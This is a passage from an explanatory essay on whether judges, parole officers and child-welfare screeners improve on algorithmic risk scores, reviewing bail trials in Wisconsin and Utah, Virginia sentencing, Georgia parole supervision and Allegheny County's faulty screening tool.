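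These results don't rule out a modest benefit. If the score never pushed the judge away from its recommendation, it changed about 6 decisions in every 100. Even if two-thirds of those changes were improvements, the error rate would fall by only about 2 percentage points. With about 945 cases in each group, a rough calculation gives a standard error of 3 or 4 points for the difference, so the trial could easily have missed a gain of that size.

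The data are also incomplete. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) covers the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, with one year of follow-up. The 2025 article uses a slightly updated version of those interim data, with around 40% of the enrolled cases, and presents its results as an illustration of its method rather than the trial's final findings.

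The interim report found one clear effect, which was that bail types and amounts varied much less when the judge had the score. Some of the lost variation may have been noise. But greater consistency does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, because a judge who responds to useful private information will also treat people with the same score differently.

Danser and colleagues summarised the final results in January 2024. The score again moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the group with the score had a new arrest or citation, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.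 Before these results were available, the county had planned to print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

Danser and colleagues suggest that the score may have been poor at predicting behaviour in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. This comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail, so it could make the score look worse than it is if judges kept the riskiest high scorers in jail. But if the score was weak, a judge would not need much private information to improve on it.

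### Bounds on the algorithm alone

The judge made every decision in the trial, so researchers have to infer the algorithm's performance from those cases. Replacing the judge with the algorithm would change only the decisions on which they disagree. For those, as in the other bail studies, the data include outcomes when the judge was lenient but not when the judge was harsh.

In the group where the judge did not see the score, 195 cases were lenient disagreements and 89 were harsh ones. Suppose that 60 of the 195 people were later arrested for a new crime and 135 were not. Following the algorithm would then have avoided 60 false negatives and added 135 false positives. What it would have done for the other 89 depends on how they would have behaved:

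| Change from following the algorithm | If none of the 89 would offend | If all 89 would offend |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | +46 | +135 |
| False negatives | −60 | +29 |
| Total errors | −14 | +164 |

More generally, let $L_1$ and $L_0$ be the numbers of lenient disagreements in which the person did and did not offend. Let $H$ be the number of harsh disagreements, and $h$ the unknown number of those people who would have offended on a signature bond. Following the algorithm changes the total harm by

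$$\ell L_0 - L_1 - \ell(H-h) + h.$$

Setting $h$ to zero gives the lowest possible value, and setting it to $H$ gives the highest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues derive the exact bounds in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. These can be narrower because they also use the other half of the trial. The judge followed 89% of the recommendations for a signature bond when shown the score, compared with 85% without it. Some of the people whose outcomes are missing in one group therefore have counterparts with known outcomes in the other, much as New York's lenient judges revealed outcomes for the kinds of people that stricter judges detained.

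Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, whatever the unobserved outcomes were. This result is convincing, but it has a lot to do with how often the algorithm recommends cash bail. In the group without the score, the algorithm would have set cash bail for 344 people, and the judge set it for 238. The judge was harsher than the algorithm in 89 cases and more lenient in 195. Even if none of the 89 people treated more harshly would have offended, the algorithm would produce more false positives as long as more than 89 of the 195 treated more leniently did not offend. That is 46% of them, and only 25% of all cases in the sample involved an arrest for a new crime.

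A stricter policy should have fewer false negatives in return. The study found no significant difference in false negatives, but the bounds are too wide to rule out that the extra cash bail would have prevented some. In the example above, the algorithm could have made anywhere from 60 fewer of these errors to 29 more.

Whether the judge does better than the algorithm therefore depends on $\ell$. In the example, the judge is certain to do better once $\ell$ exceeds 60/46, or about 1.3. In the real data, after allowing for chance, the threshold is 1.78. Below it the comparison is ambiguous, and the algorithm is not clearly better at any value between 0.01 and 100. Someone who thinks a new offence is worse than unnecessary cash bail cannot tell from this trial whether to prefer the judge or the algorithm. For white people and for women, the comparison is ambiguous more generally.

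The abstract's claim that replacing the judge yields "worse classification performance" is therefore broader than the detailed results for new crime, which show a clear overall difference only in false positives. The 2024 draft does report a significantly higher total error rate for the algorithm on new violent crime. But only 5% of cases involved a violent arrest, so almost any extra use of cash bail counts as an error by that measure.

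Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for simple rules for when to show the score and when to follow it. The best rules used the algorithm only when both scores were fairly high and the warning for violence was present. Compared with never showing the score, showing it in those cases reduced the error rate by only about 1 percentage point. The rule for when to follow the algorithm improved the worst-case estimate by 0.4 points.

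The same method can evaluate an algorithm that the court never used. The researchers gave Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in April 2024, the same facts that the PSA uses and prompted it to choose between cash bail and release. Its decisions also had substantially more false positives than the judge's, overall and in every subgroup, and generally did not differ significantly in false negatives. This is weak evidence about how well language models can rank defendants by risk, because different instructions might have made Llama 3 more lenient, and much more capable models have appeared since.

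### How both bail studies can be right

The mid-Atlantic study adjusted the algorithm's cut-off so that it released as many people as each judge did. The Wisconsin study left the algorithm's recommendations unchanged, and they were stricter than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can pass a test at the judge's release rate but fail one that uses its original, stricter recommendations.

Suppose that 25 out of 100 people would offend on a signature bond:

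| Who decides | Cash bail | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Algorithm with its own cut-off | 36 | 23 | 12 | 35 |
| Algorithm with the judge's rate of cash bail | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

This algorithm ranks people better than the judge does. When it sets cash bail for as many people as the judge does, it makes four fewer errors. With its own stricter cut-off, it makes six more false positives than the judge and one more error overall. The Wisconsin comparison uses the first two rows, and the mid-Atlantic comparison uses the first and last.

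The weight $\ell$ matters only for the first of these comparisons. If two decision-makers give signature bonds to the same number of people, the one with fewer false negatives must also have fewer false positives, so it is better whatever the weight. If the numbers differ, one decision-maker can make more errors of one kind and fewer of the other, and which is better then depends on how the errors are weighted. In the mid-Atlantic city, the recommendation was about as strict as the judges, so the weight mattered less there.

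The Wisconsin result is good evidence against following that county's recommendations automatically, at least for anyone who cares a lot about avoiding unnecessary bail. It is weak evidence that the judge had useful private information, because changing the algorithm's cut-off might have removed most of its disadvantage. The method could be used to test an algorithm that recommends cash bail as often as the judge imposed it, but the article evaluates only the recommendations the county issued.

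The judge in Wisconsin may also have been better than most of the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city, a few of whom seem to have beaten the algorithm. The Wisconsin article refers to "the same human judge" in both halves of the trial, so its result may reflect the skill of very few people. Lawyers for both sides in Dane County could also argue before the official who decided, whereas the mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing.

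Finally, the studies define harsh decisions differently. In the mid-Atlantic city, people who paid money bail counted as released, but in Dane County, setting cash bail counted as a harsh decision even if the person paid and went home. Some of the Wisconsin false positives may therefore have done much less harm than weeks in jail, which would be a reason to choose a lower $\ell$.

### When bail makes no difference

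Danser and colleagues give another possible reason why the score had no effect on crime or missed hearings. They estimate that only about 5% of people in Dane County would misbehave after a signature bond but not after, for example, low cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way whatever the judge decided. If that is right, many of the "false negatives" were offences that cash bail would not have prevented, so it is odd to call the signature bond a mistake in those cases.

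Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, try to take this into account by sorting people according to what they would do under both decisions:

| Type | New offence if released | New offence after cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary risk score treats "preventable" and "hopeless" people alike, because both would offend if released without cash bail. But cash bail would stop only the preventable group from offending. Imai and colleagues propose scores that separate the two groups, and a way to judge decisions by values the user chooses, such as the cost of cash bail and the regret of imposing it on someone who would have been safe without it.

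Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so this requires stronger assumptions. The main one is that, among people with the same recorded facts and recommendation, the judge's decision is unrelated to how they would behave. The Wisconsin analysis does not need this assumption, which would be hard to defend in a court where the judge meets the defendant and may learn something relevant that the researchers don't know.

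Imai and colleagues therefore use a separate trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges there made the first bail decision without a hearing. They saw only the charges, a short sworn statement from the police, any criminal history they looked up online and, in half the cases, the PSA. The researchers obtained the same materials and used a language model to help account for the text of the police statements. The assumption is much more plausible here, though it could still fail if the model missed details in the text that influenced the judges.

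The Utah judges were far harsher than the algorithm. Without seeing the score, they set cash bail in about four-fifths of the cases where it recommended release. Seeing the score made them more lenient, and release without bail rose from 18% to 24% of all cases. The excess of unnecessary bail in Wisconsin was therefore not an inevitable result of using the PSA, because its scores are calculated the same way everywhere but the formula that turns them into recommendations is set locally.

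Whether showing the score improved decisions in Utah depends on the values chosen. Showing it looks better when cash bail is treated as a serious harm, as one would expect of a tool that makes judges more lenient. For many other combinations of values, the answer is ambiguous. Imai and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration of the framework and have not built a triage score for any court to use.

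The Utah data also contain a hint that the judges noticed something the recommendation missed. In the group where judges did not see the score, among people the algorithm recommended releasing, 14.0% of those given cash bail were later arrested or cited for a new crime, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. Among people it did not recommend releasing, the figures were 23.1% and 17.4%. The judges may have identified riskier people, perhaps from the police statements, although they might have used only the detailed criminal record behind the yes-or-no recommendation. Or cash bail itself may have made some people more likely to offend, in which case the judges' decisions would have caused part of the gap.

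## Sentencing in Virginia and parole supervision

Sentencing judges can consider how much blame a person deserves as well as risk, whereas the mid-Atlantic bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so a judge who keeps a 20-year-old with a high risk score out of prison may know that he is more likely to reoffend than the 45-year-old she sends there.

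Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, study sentencing in Virginia, where judges began receiving risk scores in some felony cases in the early 2000s.

### A tick in a box

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk score to help choose which ones. Courts across the state began using the score in July 2002. It covers people convicted of drug offenses, larceny or fraud who have no violent record and for whom sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison.

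A prosecutor or probation officer adds up points for criminal record, employment, marital status, gender and age, among other things. The total is meant to predict a new felony conviction within three years. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been in adult jail or prison five or more times adds 9.

If the total score falls below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends diversion, which means probation or, for someone facing prison, perhaps a shorter jail term. Otherwise the guidelines' recommendation of jail or prison stands. A judge therefore makes a harsh override by refusing to divert a low scorer and a lenient one by diverting a high scorer.

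Harsh overrides were more common than compliance. Judges diverted only 44% of the people with a tick in the box, and 16% of those without one. In 2016 the first figure was still only 42%, according to *Judging Risk*, a study of how Virginia judges use the score. (The judge is not the only person involved. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence that the judge then approves.)

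The tick had some influence. Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just above and just below the cut-off, who should be alike in most other ways. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. This gap was largest in the first two years and hard to detect in most later ones.

### No fall in reoffending

The researchers estimated the overall effect by comparing cases that qualified for the score with cases that did not, before and after July 2002. The share of eligible people who went to jail or prison did not change. Sentences became about 10% longer for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and 7% shorter for the fifth with the lowest.

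Reoffending did not fall, although it should if the same number of people go to prison and more of them are high-risk. The 2019 paper reports a small but statistically significant rise of about 1 percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. The estimate in the published article's *Online Appendix* (2023) is 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

One possible reason, that prison makes people more likely to offend, fits poorly with the evidence. People just above the cut-off were 8 points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years, presumably in part because they spent more of that time locked up. Another possible reason is that the score is a weak predictor of reoffending. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranks them correctly about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A machine-learning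 model that Stevenson and Doleac built with much more information reached 59%, so a better formula would not have helped much.

The explanation Stevenson and Doleac emphasise is that judges were reluctant to lock up young people. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion, on both sides of the cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated full compliance, in which every low scorer gets diversion and everyone else's sentence depends only on the score and the guidelines. Young people's chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older people's, compared with an actual rise of 4 points.

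Stevenson and Doleac think leniency toward young defendants was probably not a mistake, because the law often treats young people as more impulsive and less to blame. Every state has separate courts for juveniles, and some have special provisions for offenders in their early twenties. If the law lets a judge consider youth, she may intentionally choose a sentence that leaves a riskier person in the community. Critics can argue that she gave too little weight to safety, but that would not show that she misjudged the risk.

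Leniency toward the young accounts for some of the lenient overrides, but not for judges' refusal to divert 56% of the people with low scores. Some judges may have thought the crime deserved prison whatever the risk, and others may have had nowhere else to send people. In the survey reported in *Judging Risk*, a strong majority of judges said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison, and the use of alternative sentences varied with the local supply of treatment services.

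Some departures from the score are much harder to defend than leniency toward young defendants. The appendix shows that Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. The gap remained after Stevenson and Doleac adjusted for a second risk score that used race as a predictor, so differences in recorded risk do not seem to explain it. Introducing the tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide, but in the courts where the tick had the most influence, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'.

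### Omitted-payoff bias

Economists call the general problem omitted-payoff bias. When researchers evaluate decisions by one outcome but the decision-maker pursues several, a choice that serves her other goals can look like a bad prediction.

Suppose a judge has to send one of two people to prison for similar thefts. The 20-year-old has a 40% chance of reoffending if he stays free, and the 45-year-old has a 30% chance. The judge thinks the younger man is less to blame and that prison is worse for him, and she would accept an extra 0.15 expected offences to spare him.

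| | Imprison the 20-year-old | Imprison the 45-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Expected offences by the one who stays free | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Extra harm of imprisoning the younger man | 0.15 | 0 |
| Total harm, as the judge sees it | 0.45 | 0.40 |

She imprisons the 45-year-old. A researcher who counts only reoffending would conclude that she makes 10 extra offences likely for every hundred such pairs.

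More generally, let $p_i$ be person $i$'s risk and $w_i$ the strength of any other reason to spare him, measured in offences. If the judge spares $i$ and imprisons $j$, the net cost by her own standards is

$$(p_i - p_j) - (w_i - w_j).$$

The researcher measures only the first bracket. The second is the bias, and it doesn't average out over many cases if judges consistently favour one group. Comparing the judge with an algorithm at the same release rate doesn't remove it either. In the example, the judge and the algorithm would each imprison one person, so her mercy would look like a disagreement about ranking.

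Now imagine a second judge who gives no weight to youth but wrongly believes that the 20-year-old's risk is 25%. Like the first judge, she imprisons the 45-year-old, but she does so because of a prediction mistake. The court's records look the same in both cases.

The simplest way to tell these judges apart would be to ask each to estimate the risk before sentencing. The first would say 40% and the second 25%. A court could also tell them the true figures, which should change only the second judge's decision. Virginia's tool was a crude version of this experiment. Incarceration of young people rose by about a quarter of the increase that full compliance would have produced, which is consistent with a mixture of the two kinds of judge. But the cover sheet gave no probabilities, so judges may never have learned how risky young defendants were, and some may have followed the tick on the sheet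 without changing their own views.

Another test is to compare people of the same age. A judge who is lenient toward young people but predicts risk well should still imprison the riskier of two 20-year-olds. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier bail studies may have exaggerated judges' errors because judges are reluctant to jail young people. Angelova and colleagues later found that most bail judges also did worse than the algorithm within each age group, which weighs against that idea.

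Written reasons might help, although people can invent respectable reasons after the fact. Virginia judges must justify any sentence outside the guidelines, which should include diverting a high scorer from prison. But a judge who imprisons a low scorer within the usual range complies with the guidelines and doesn't have to explain the decision.

Stevenson and Doleac also checked whether judges' departures tracked risk as measured by a second model, which used a fuller criminal record. They found no sign of this, so judges do not seem to have been correcting the score with recorded facts it left out. The test could not detect information that only the judge had. The published abstract calls the departures "suggestive of alternative objectives" (Stevenson and Doleac 2024), and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

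### Agreeing to avoid blame

One such objective may be self-protection. In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only make the guidelines harsher. High scores raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% afterwards. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them cover if someone they had treated leniently reoffended.

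Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found stronger evidence that recommendations can work this way. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level, so the recommendation gave them no new information about defendants. It still increased lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%, after Albright adjusted for some judges having previously ignored the risk levels. She suggests that judges expect less blame for a bad outcome if they followed a recommendation. So agreeing with an algorithm, like overriding it, does not necessarily reflect information.

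### Parole supervision in Georgia

Parole officers in Georgia decide how closely to supervise people who have left prison. Each person's risk score from 1 to 10 comes with a recommended level of supervision, which is standard (1–5), high (6–8) or specialised (9–10), but officers can choose a different level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines people released between 2013 and 2015. Powell works for the state agency that supervises them.

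Officers overrode the recommendation in about 24% of 16,140 cases, with roughly equal numbers of harsh and lenient overrides. The main analysis covers the 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off. Among them were 1,254 lenient overrides and 941 harsh ones, although one of the paper's tables swaps these counts. The share with a new arrest within three years was:

| Recommended level | Officer followed it | Harsh override | Lenient override |
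|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 51.8% | – |
| High | 63.3% | 56.3% | 62.4% |
| Specialised | 68.1% | – | 66.6% |

After adjusting for people's backgrounds, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that harsh overrides were associated with a rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower. Lenient overrides made no detectable difference. They conclude that officers are good at identifying people who benefit from stricter supervision.

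Unlike the bail studies, this parole study has an outcome for everybody, because people on parole live in the community whatever the officer decides. Researchers can therefore see how people did after harsh overrides as well as lenient ones. But supervision may prevent arrests or help the police make them, so researchers still can't see how people whose level was overridden would have done at the recommended level.

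Among people recommended for high supervision, 56% of those whom officers moved up to specialised supervision were rearrested, compared with 63% of those whom officers left where they were. If specialised supervision prevents 10 arrests per hundred people, the rate for those moved up would otherwise have been about 66%, so officers had found riskier people. If the extra supervision prevents nothing, officers were spending their time on people who were safer than average.

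The same goes for the lenient overrides. If less supervision leads to 10 more arrests per hundred people, those whom officers moved down would have had an arrest rate of only 52% at the recommended level, which would mean officers had spotted unusually safe people. If less supervision makes no difference, they were ordinary cases. So we can't tell how much the officers knew without knowing how much supervision reduces arrests.

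The paper describes the assignment of parole officers as random, so researchers could have compared people whose officers often make harsh overrides with people whose officers rarely do. The main estimates instead compare people who received an override with people who did not, and these groups differ. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers gave harsh overrides to riskier people, so the true benefit of these overrides is even larger than the estimates suggest. People with harsh overrides did have more convictions for violent crimes, but they were also about a year older than people whose officers followed the score and had fewer past arrests for drugs and property crime. Those last two differences could explain a lower rearrest rate even if supervision had no effect.

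Omitted-payoff bias may matter here too. The study counts any new felony or misdemeanour arrest equally, but an officer who supervises someone with a violent past more closely may be trying to prevent a serious assault and care little about shoplifting.

The lenient overrides are easier to defend on practical grounds. People who got less supervision than the score recommended had an average of 6.2 past felony arrests, compared with 5.6 for those whose officers followed the score, yet they were rearrested about as often. The overrides saved officers' time whether or not the officers chose the right people. But if supervision has little effect, the agency could have saved the same time by lowering the level for people picked at random.

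## Child-abuse call screeners in Allegheny County

We can't tell from Georgia's records how much parole officers knew, because the supervision they chose may have changed what happened next. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers another way to study overrides. For more than a year, staff on the county's child-abuse hotline saw risk scores that were often wrong. Researchers later calculated the scores staff should have seen, so they could check whether staff had followed the errors.

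### The score and who may override it

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports a family to the hotline, a call screener takes down the details, looks the family up in the county's records and recommends whether the agency should investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision, and both see the tool's score, which runs from 1 to 20. The law requires an investigation for some calls, such as those alleging sexual abuse, so the score matters only for the rest.

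The first version of the tool combined two models, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the agency did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the agency did investigate. The tool displayed the highest score from either model for any child in the family. If a girl scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and her brother scored 10 and 3, the screener saw 15.

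Both models used county records of earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history, mental-health services and public benefits. Screeners could look at the same records and also knew what the caller had just said.

A foster-care score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", but a supervisor could still decide against it (a lenient override) if they documented the reasons. Supervisors did this for 21% of the children labelled mandatory, according to Cheng and colleagues. Investigating a family with a low score (a harsh override) needed no special approval.

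### The wrong scores

When a screener ran the tool, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected scores recalculated from the proper inputs. A corrected score is what the tool would have displayed if it had worked, not the family's true risk.

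The same researchers revised the paper in 2022. The counts in the revision, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, imply that only about one displayed score in five was exactly right:

| Displayed score | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Most errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than 5 points. But a small error could remove the mandatory label. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried the label, 1,958 (69%) did not, while only 41 referrals carried it by mistake.

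The fault created a natural experiment by varying the displayed scores much as an experimenter might. Two families might both have a displayed score of 12, which is correct for one but should have been 17 for the other because the tool missed several earlier reports. Screeners who followed only the displayed score would investigate both kinds of family equally often, so if they investigate the second kind more, they must be using other information.

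De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Staff also investigated around 30% of families with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those with the lowest corrected scores. Among families whose corrected score called for a mandatory investigation, the investigation rate was about the same regardless of the displayed score, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

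Staff took some account of the tool. The overall investigation rate stayed at around 45% after the county introduced it, but investigations shifted towards families with high corrected scores. Among families whose corrected score was in the range for mandatory investigation, the rate rose from 58% to 71%.

That rise is puzzling because the label often failed to appear. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that working with the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to a family's history.

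### Scores that were too high

The evidence that staff caught scores that were too high is much weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that staff investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory label, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake. If the second figure is based on about 41 families, as the revised paper's count suggests, its standard error is roughly 8 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

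In the revised analysis, a mistaken label seems instead to have made an investigation more likely, and those investigations seem to have led to help for the family less often. Both estimates are uncertain, but they fit automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. The need for a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged staff from dropping these cases.

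De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The research found that judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly high. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low. They may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily.

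### How much did staff correct?

The gap between 60% and 30% probably exaggerates how far staff corrected the errors, because the errors were not random. Queries that wrongly returned zero made no difference to families whose true count was zero, so the fault mostly affected families with a history, whose new allegations may also have been more serious. Fogliato and colleagues could predict the size of the error from a case's features much better than chance.

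Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tried to separate these influences using 14,475 referrals. At the same displayed score, staff were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate families whose score was too low than families whose score was correct. Controlling for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor reduced the gap to 12 points. When scores were too high, the adjusted investigation rate was about 4 points lower than when they were correct, so staff seem to have corrected a little for these errors too.

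The corrected scores also call for caution because the researchers calculated them later, when some records had changed for ordinary reasons. The agency might have identified a different adult as the perpetrator, for example. If an investigation led to such changes, investigated families could have higher corrected scores even though the screener had noticed nothing. Fogliato and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

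De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that screeners coped well because many had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners who had worked without the tool, 16 junior screeners who had not, and 49 temporary staff. For referrals without a mandatory label, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low. Senior screeners investigated more families at every displayed score, and junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely. But experience made no clear difference to how well staff made up for the fault.

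### Catching a fault and outpredicting a tool

Screeners could open the records that the tool had misread. They did not know about the fault, but they did not need to notice that a score was wrong to override it. Cheng and colleagues report that screeners made a recommendation before running the tool, although Cheng and Chouldechova describe the score as coming first. If the recommendation came first, many harsh overrides may have been opinions that staff formed from the file and then kept.

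Staff who investigated more of the families with long records would look well informed when judged against the displayed score, even if they knew nothing that a working tool would have missed. In that case, their choices would add information to the displayed score but not to the inputs the tool should have used. The same was true of the judge who improved on a crude bail score by treating a missed hearing as a worse sign than a pending charge. Once the county fixed the database, the staff's choices among families with the same score would be no better than random.

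The Allegheny study is good evidence that people can protect an agency from a broken tool, which matters because any agency's software can fail. However, the study provides only weak evidence that people can predict better than a working tool. An automatic check for suspicious zeros might also have caught the fault.

The tool displayed only a number, which may have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that if it had also listed the inputs, staff might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and not opened the records.

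Some evidence suggests that staff knew more than a working tool would have told them. Fogliato and colleagues found that, among families with the same corrected score, the odds that staff would investigate were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. A falsely low score gives staff no reason to investigate, so something else about these families must have worried them. Investigations of these families also had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case, so the families may have been riskier than even their corrected scores implied.

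But the social workers who investigate a family can see its history too. If a long history makes both the screener and the investigator more likely to act, their decisions will agree whether or not the child is in more danger. The comparison also leaves out every family the agency did not investigate.

### A smaller gap between Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues asked what would happen to racial disparities if the county let the tool decide. They imagined a policy of investigating every child with a corrected score of 15 or more, and compared it with what workers actually did between August 2016 and May 2018:

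| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The paper's abstract credits workers with reducing the disparity from 20% to 9%, but the 20% is for a policy the county never used. The actual gap fell only from 11.3 points to 9, and the agency investigated a larger share of both groups. A cut-off of 15 also produces one of the widest gaps under the tool alone, although workers had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off from 10 up.

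Fogliato and colleagues found a similar result when they counted referrals rather than children and set the tool to select as many families for investigation as staff did. The gap in investigation rates between referrals involving Black children and other referrals was 9 percentage points both before and after the county adopted the tool, and would have been 15 points under the tool alone. It would have selected 65% of referrals from poorer neighbourhoods and 54% of the rest, while staff selected 58% and 57%. Both studies use the same county's records, so they are not independent.

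Comparing the years before and after adoption can't isolate the tool's effect, because other things may also have changed. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial, found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-scoring children.

Workers' decisions produced a smaller racial gap through overrides in both directions. Of all Black children, workers declined to investigate 22.3% whom the tool would have investigated, and investigated 13.1% whom it would not have. The corresponding figures for white children were 17.6% and about 19.5%. (The paper gives the last figure as 29.5%, which is inconsistent with its totals.) Workers departed from the tool's hypothetical policy for more than a third of the children in each group.

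With so many disagreements, the gap could have narrowed even if workers knew nothing useful. Suppose they had followed the tool for half of the children and investigated a random 60% of the other half, regardless of race. They would have investigated 65.5% of Black children and 55.5% of white children, a gap of 10 points. Random overrides narrow the gap because they make decisions depend less on the score, which differs between the groups. The fall from 20 points to 9 therefore isn't evidence that workers chose the right families.

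### How workers explained their decisions

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Staff said they treated the score as one piece of information and looked at how the facts of a case fitted together. One screener recommended investigating a mother of four despite a score of 11, which the screener considered low. The report combined alleged drug use, young children, dental problems and an earlier truancy case, and the screener would not have recommended an investigation if only one or two of these had been present.

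Staff also complained that the tool did not properly account for the new allegation. Another screener did not want to investigate a family with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have served no purpose. The child's custody status was useful private information about whether to investigate, but it doesn't show that the tool had misjudged the family's history.

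Most of those interviewed thought the tool gave overly high scores to families who had often dealt with public agencies. A family that uses public mental-health services leaves records with the county, while a richer family that pays a private therapist may leave none. Since Black families in the county have more contact with these agencies on average, discounting such records would narrow the racial gap even if workers never considered race.

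Five screeners said they considered race to account for biased reporting. One described a white boy who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist for five years. The dentist had not reported the family, and the screener believed this was because the boy was white. Other staff said they ignored race, and one supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

These accounts are plausible but do not establish what caused the pattern. The researchers showed staff the figures on racial disparities during the interviews, so some may have been explaining a result they had just learned about. The interviews also took place at least three years after the decisions in the data. By then the county was using a second version of the tool, which no longer counted public benefits.

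Cheng and Chouldechova offer another explanation for part of the racial pattern. At the same displayed score, staff were more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children than those involving white children, but the fault had inflated white children's scores more often. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for these errors. Fogliato and colleagues, who used different groups and a different model, still found that staff investigated referrals involving Black children more often at the same corrected score. It is therefore unclear whether staff treated otherwise similar families differently.

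### Which decisions were right?

Narrowing a racial gap makes decisions more accurate only if the gap does not reflect real differences in risk. Cheng and colleagues accept that greater need in one group could justify more investigations of that group, and they found that the tool was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict. The overrides narrowed the gap but made decisions less accurate by that measure.

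They argue that workers had other goals, such as protecting children from immediate danger, while the tool predicted events over the next two years. The same omitted-payoff problem arose in Virginia. A worker who decides not to investigate a family because the child is already in custody may be right even if someone reports the family again.

The measure of accuracy is also doubtful. Bail records contain no outcome for detained defendants, which is the selective labels problem. Child-protection records contain later events for every child, but the agency's decision affects which events occur. An investigation may turn up reasons to remove the child. Without one, the agency may never learn what was happening at home, and the record will show only whether somebody called again.

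Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. These rules can favour either side when a worker overrides the tool:

| Worker's override | Effect on removals | Effect on new reports |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves alone a family the tool would investigate | Fewer, which makes the worker look right | More, which makes the tool look right |
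| Investigates a family the tool would leave alone | More, which makes the worker look right | Fewer, which makes the tool look right |

The effects on removals and new reports are reasonable assumptions. They would bias the comparison in opposite directions, so the net bias could be towards the worker or the tool, and the records are not enough to determine which.

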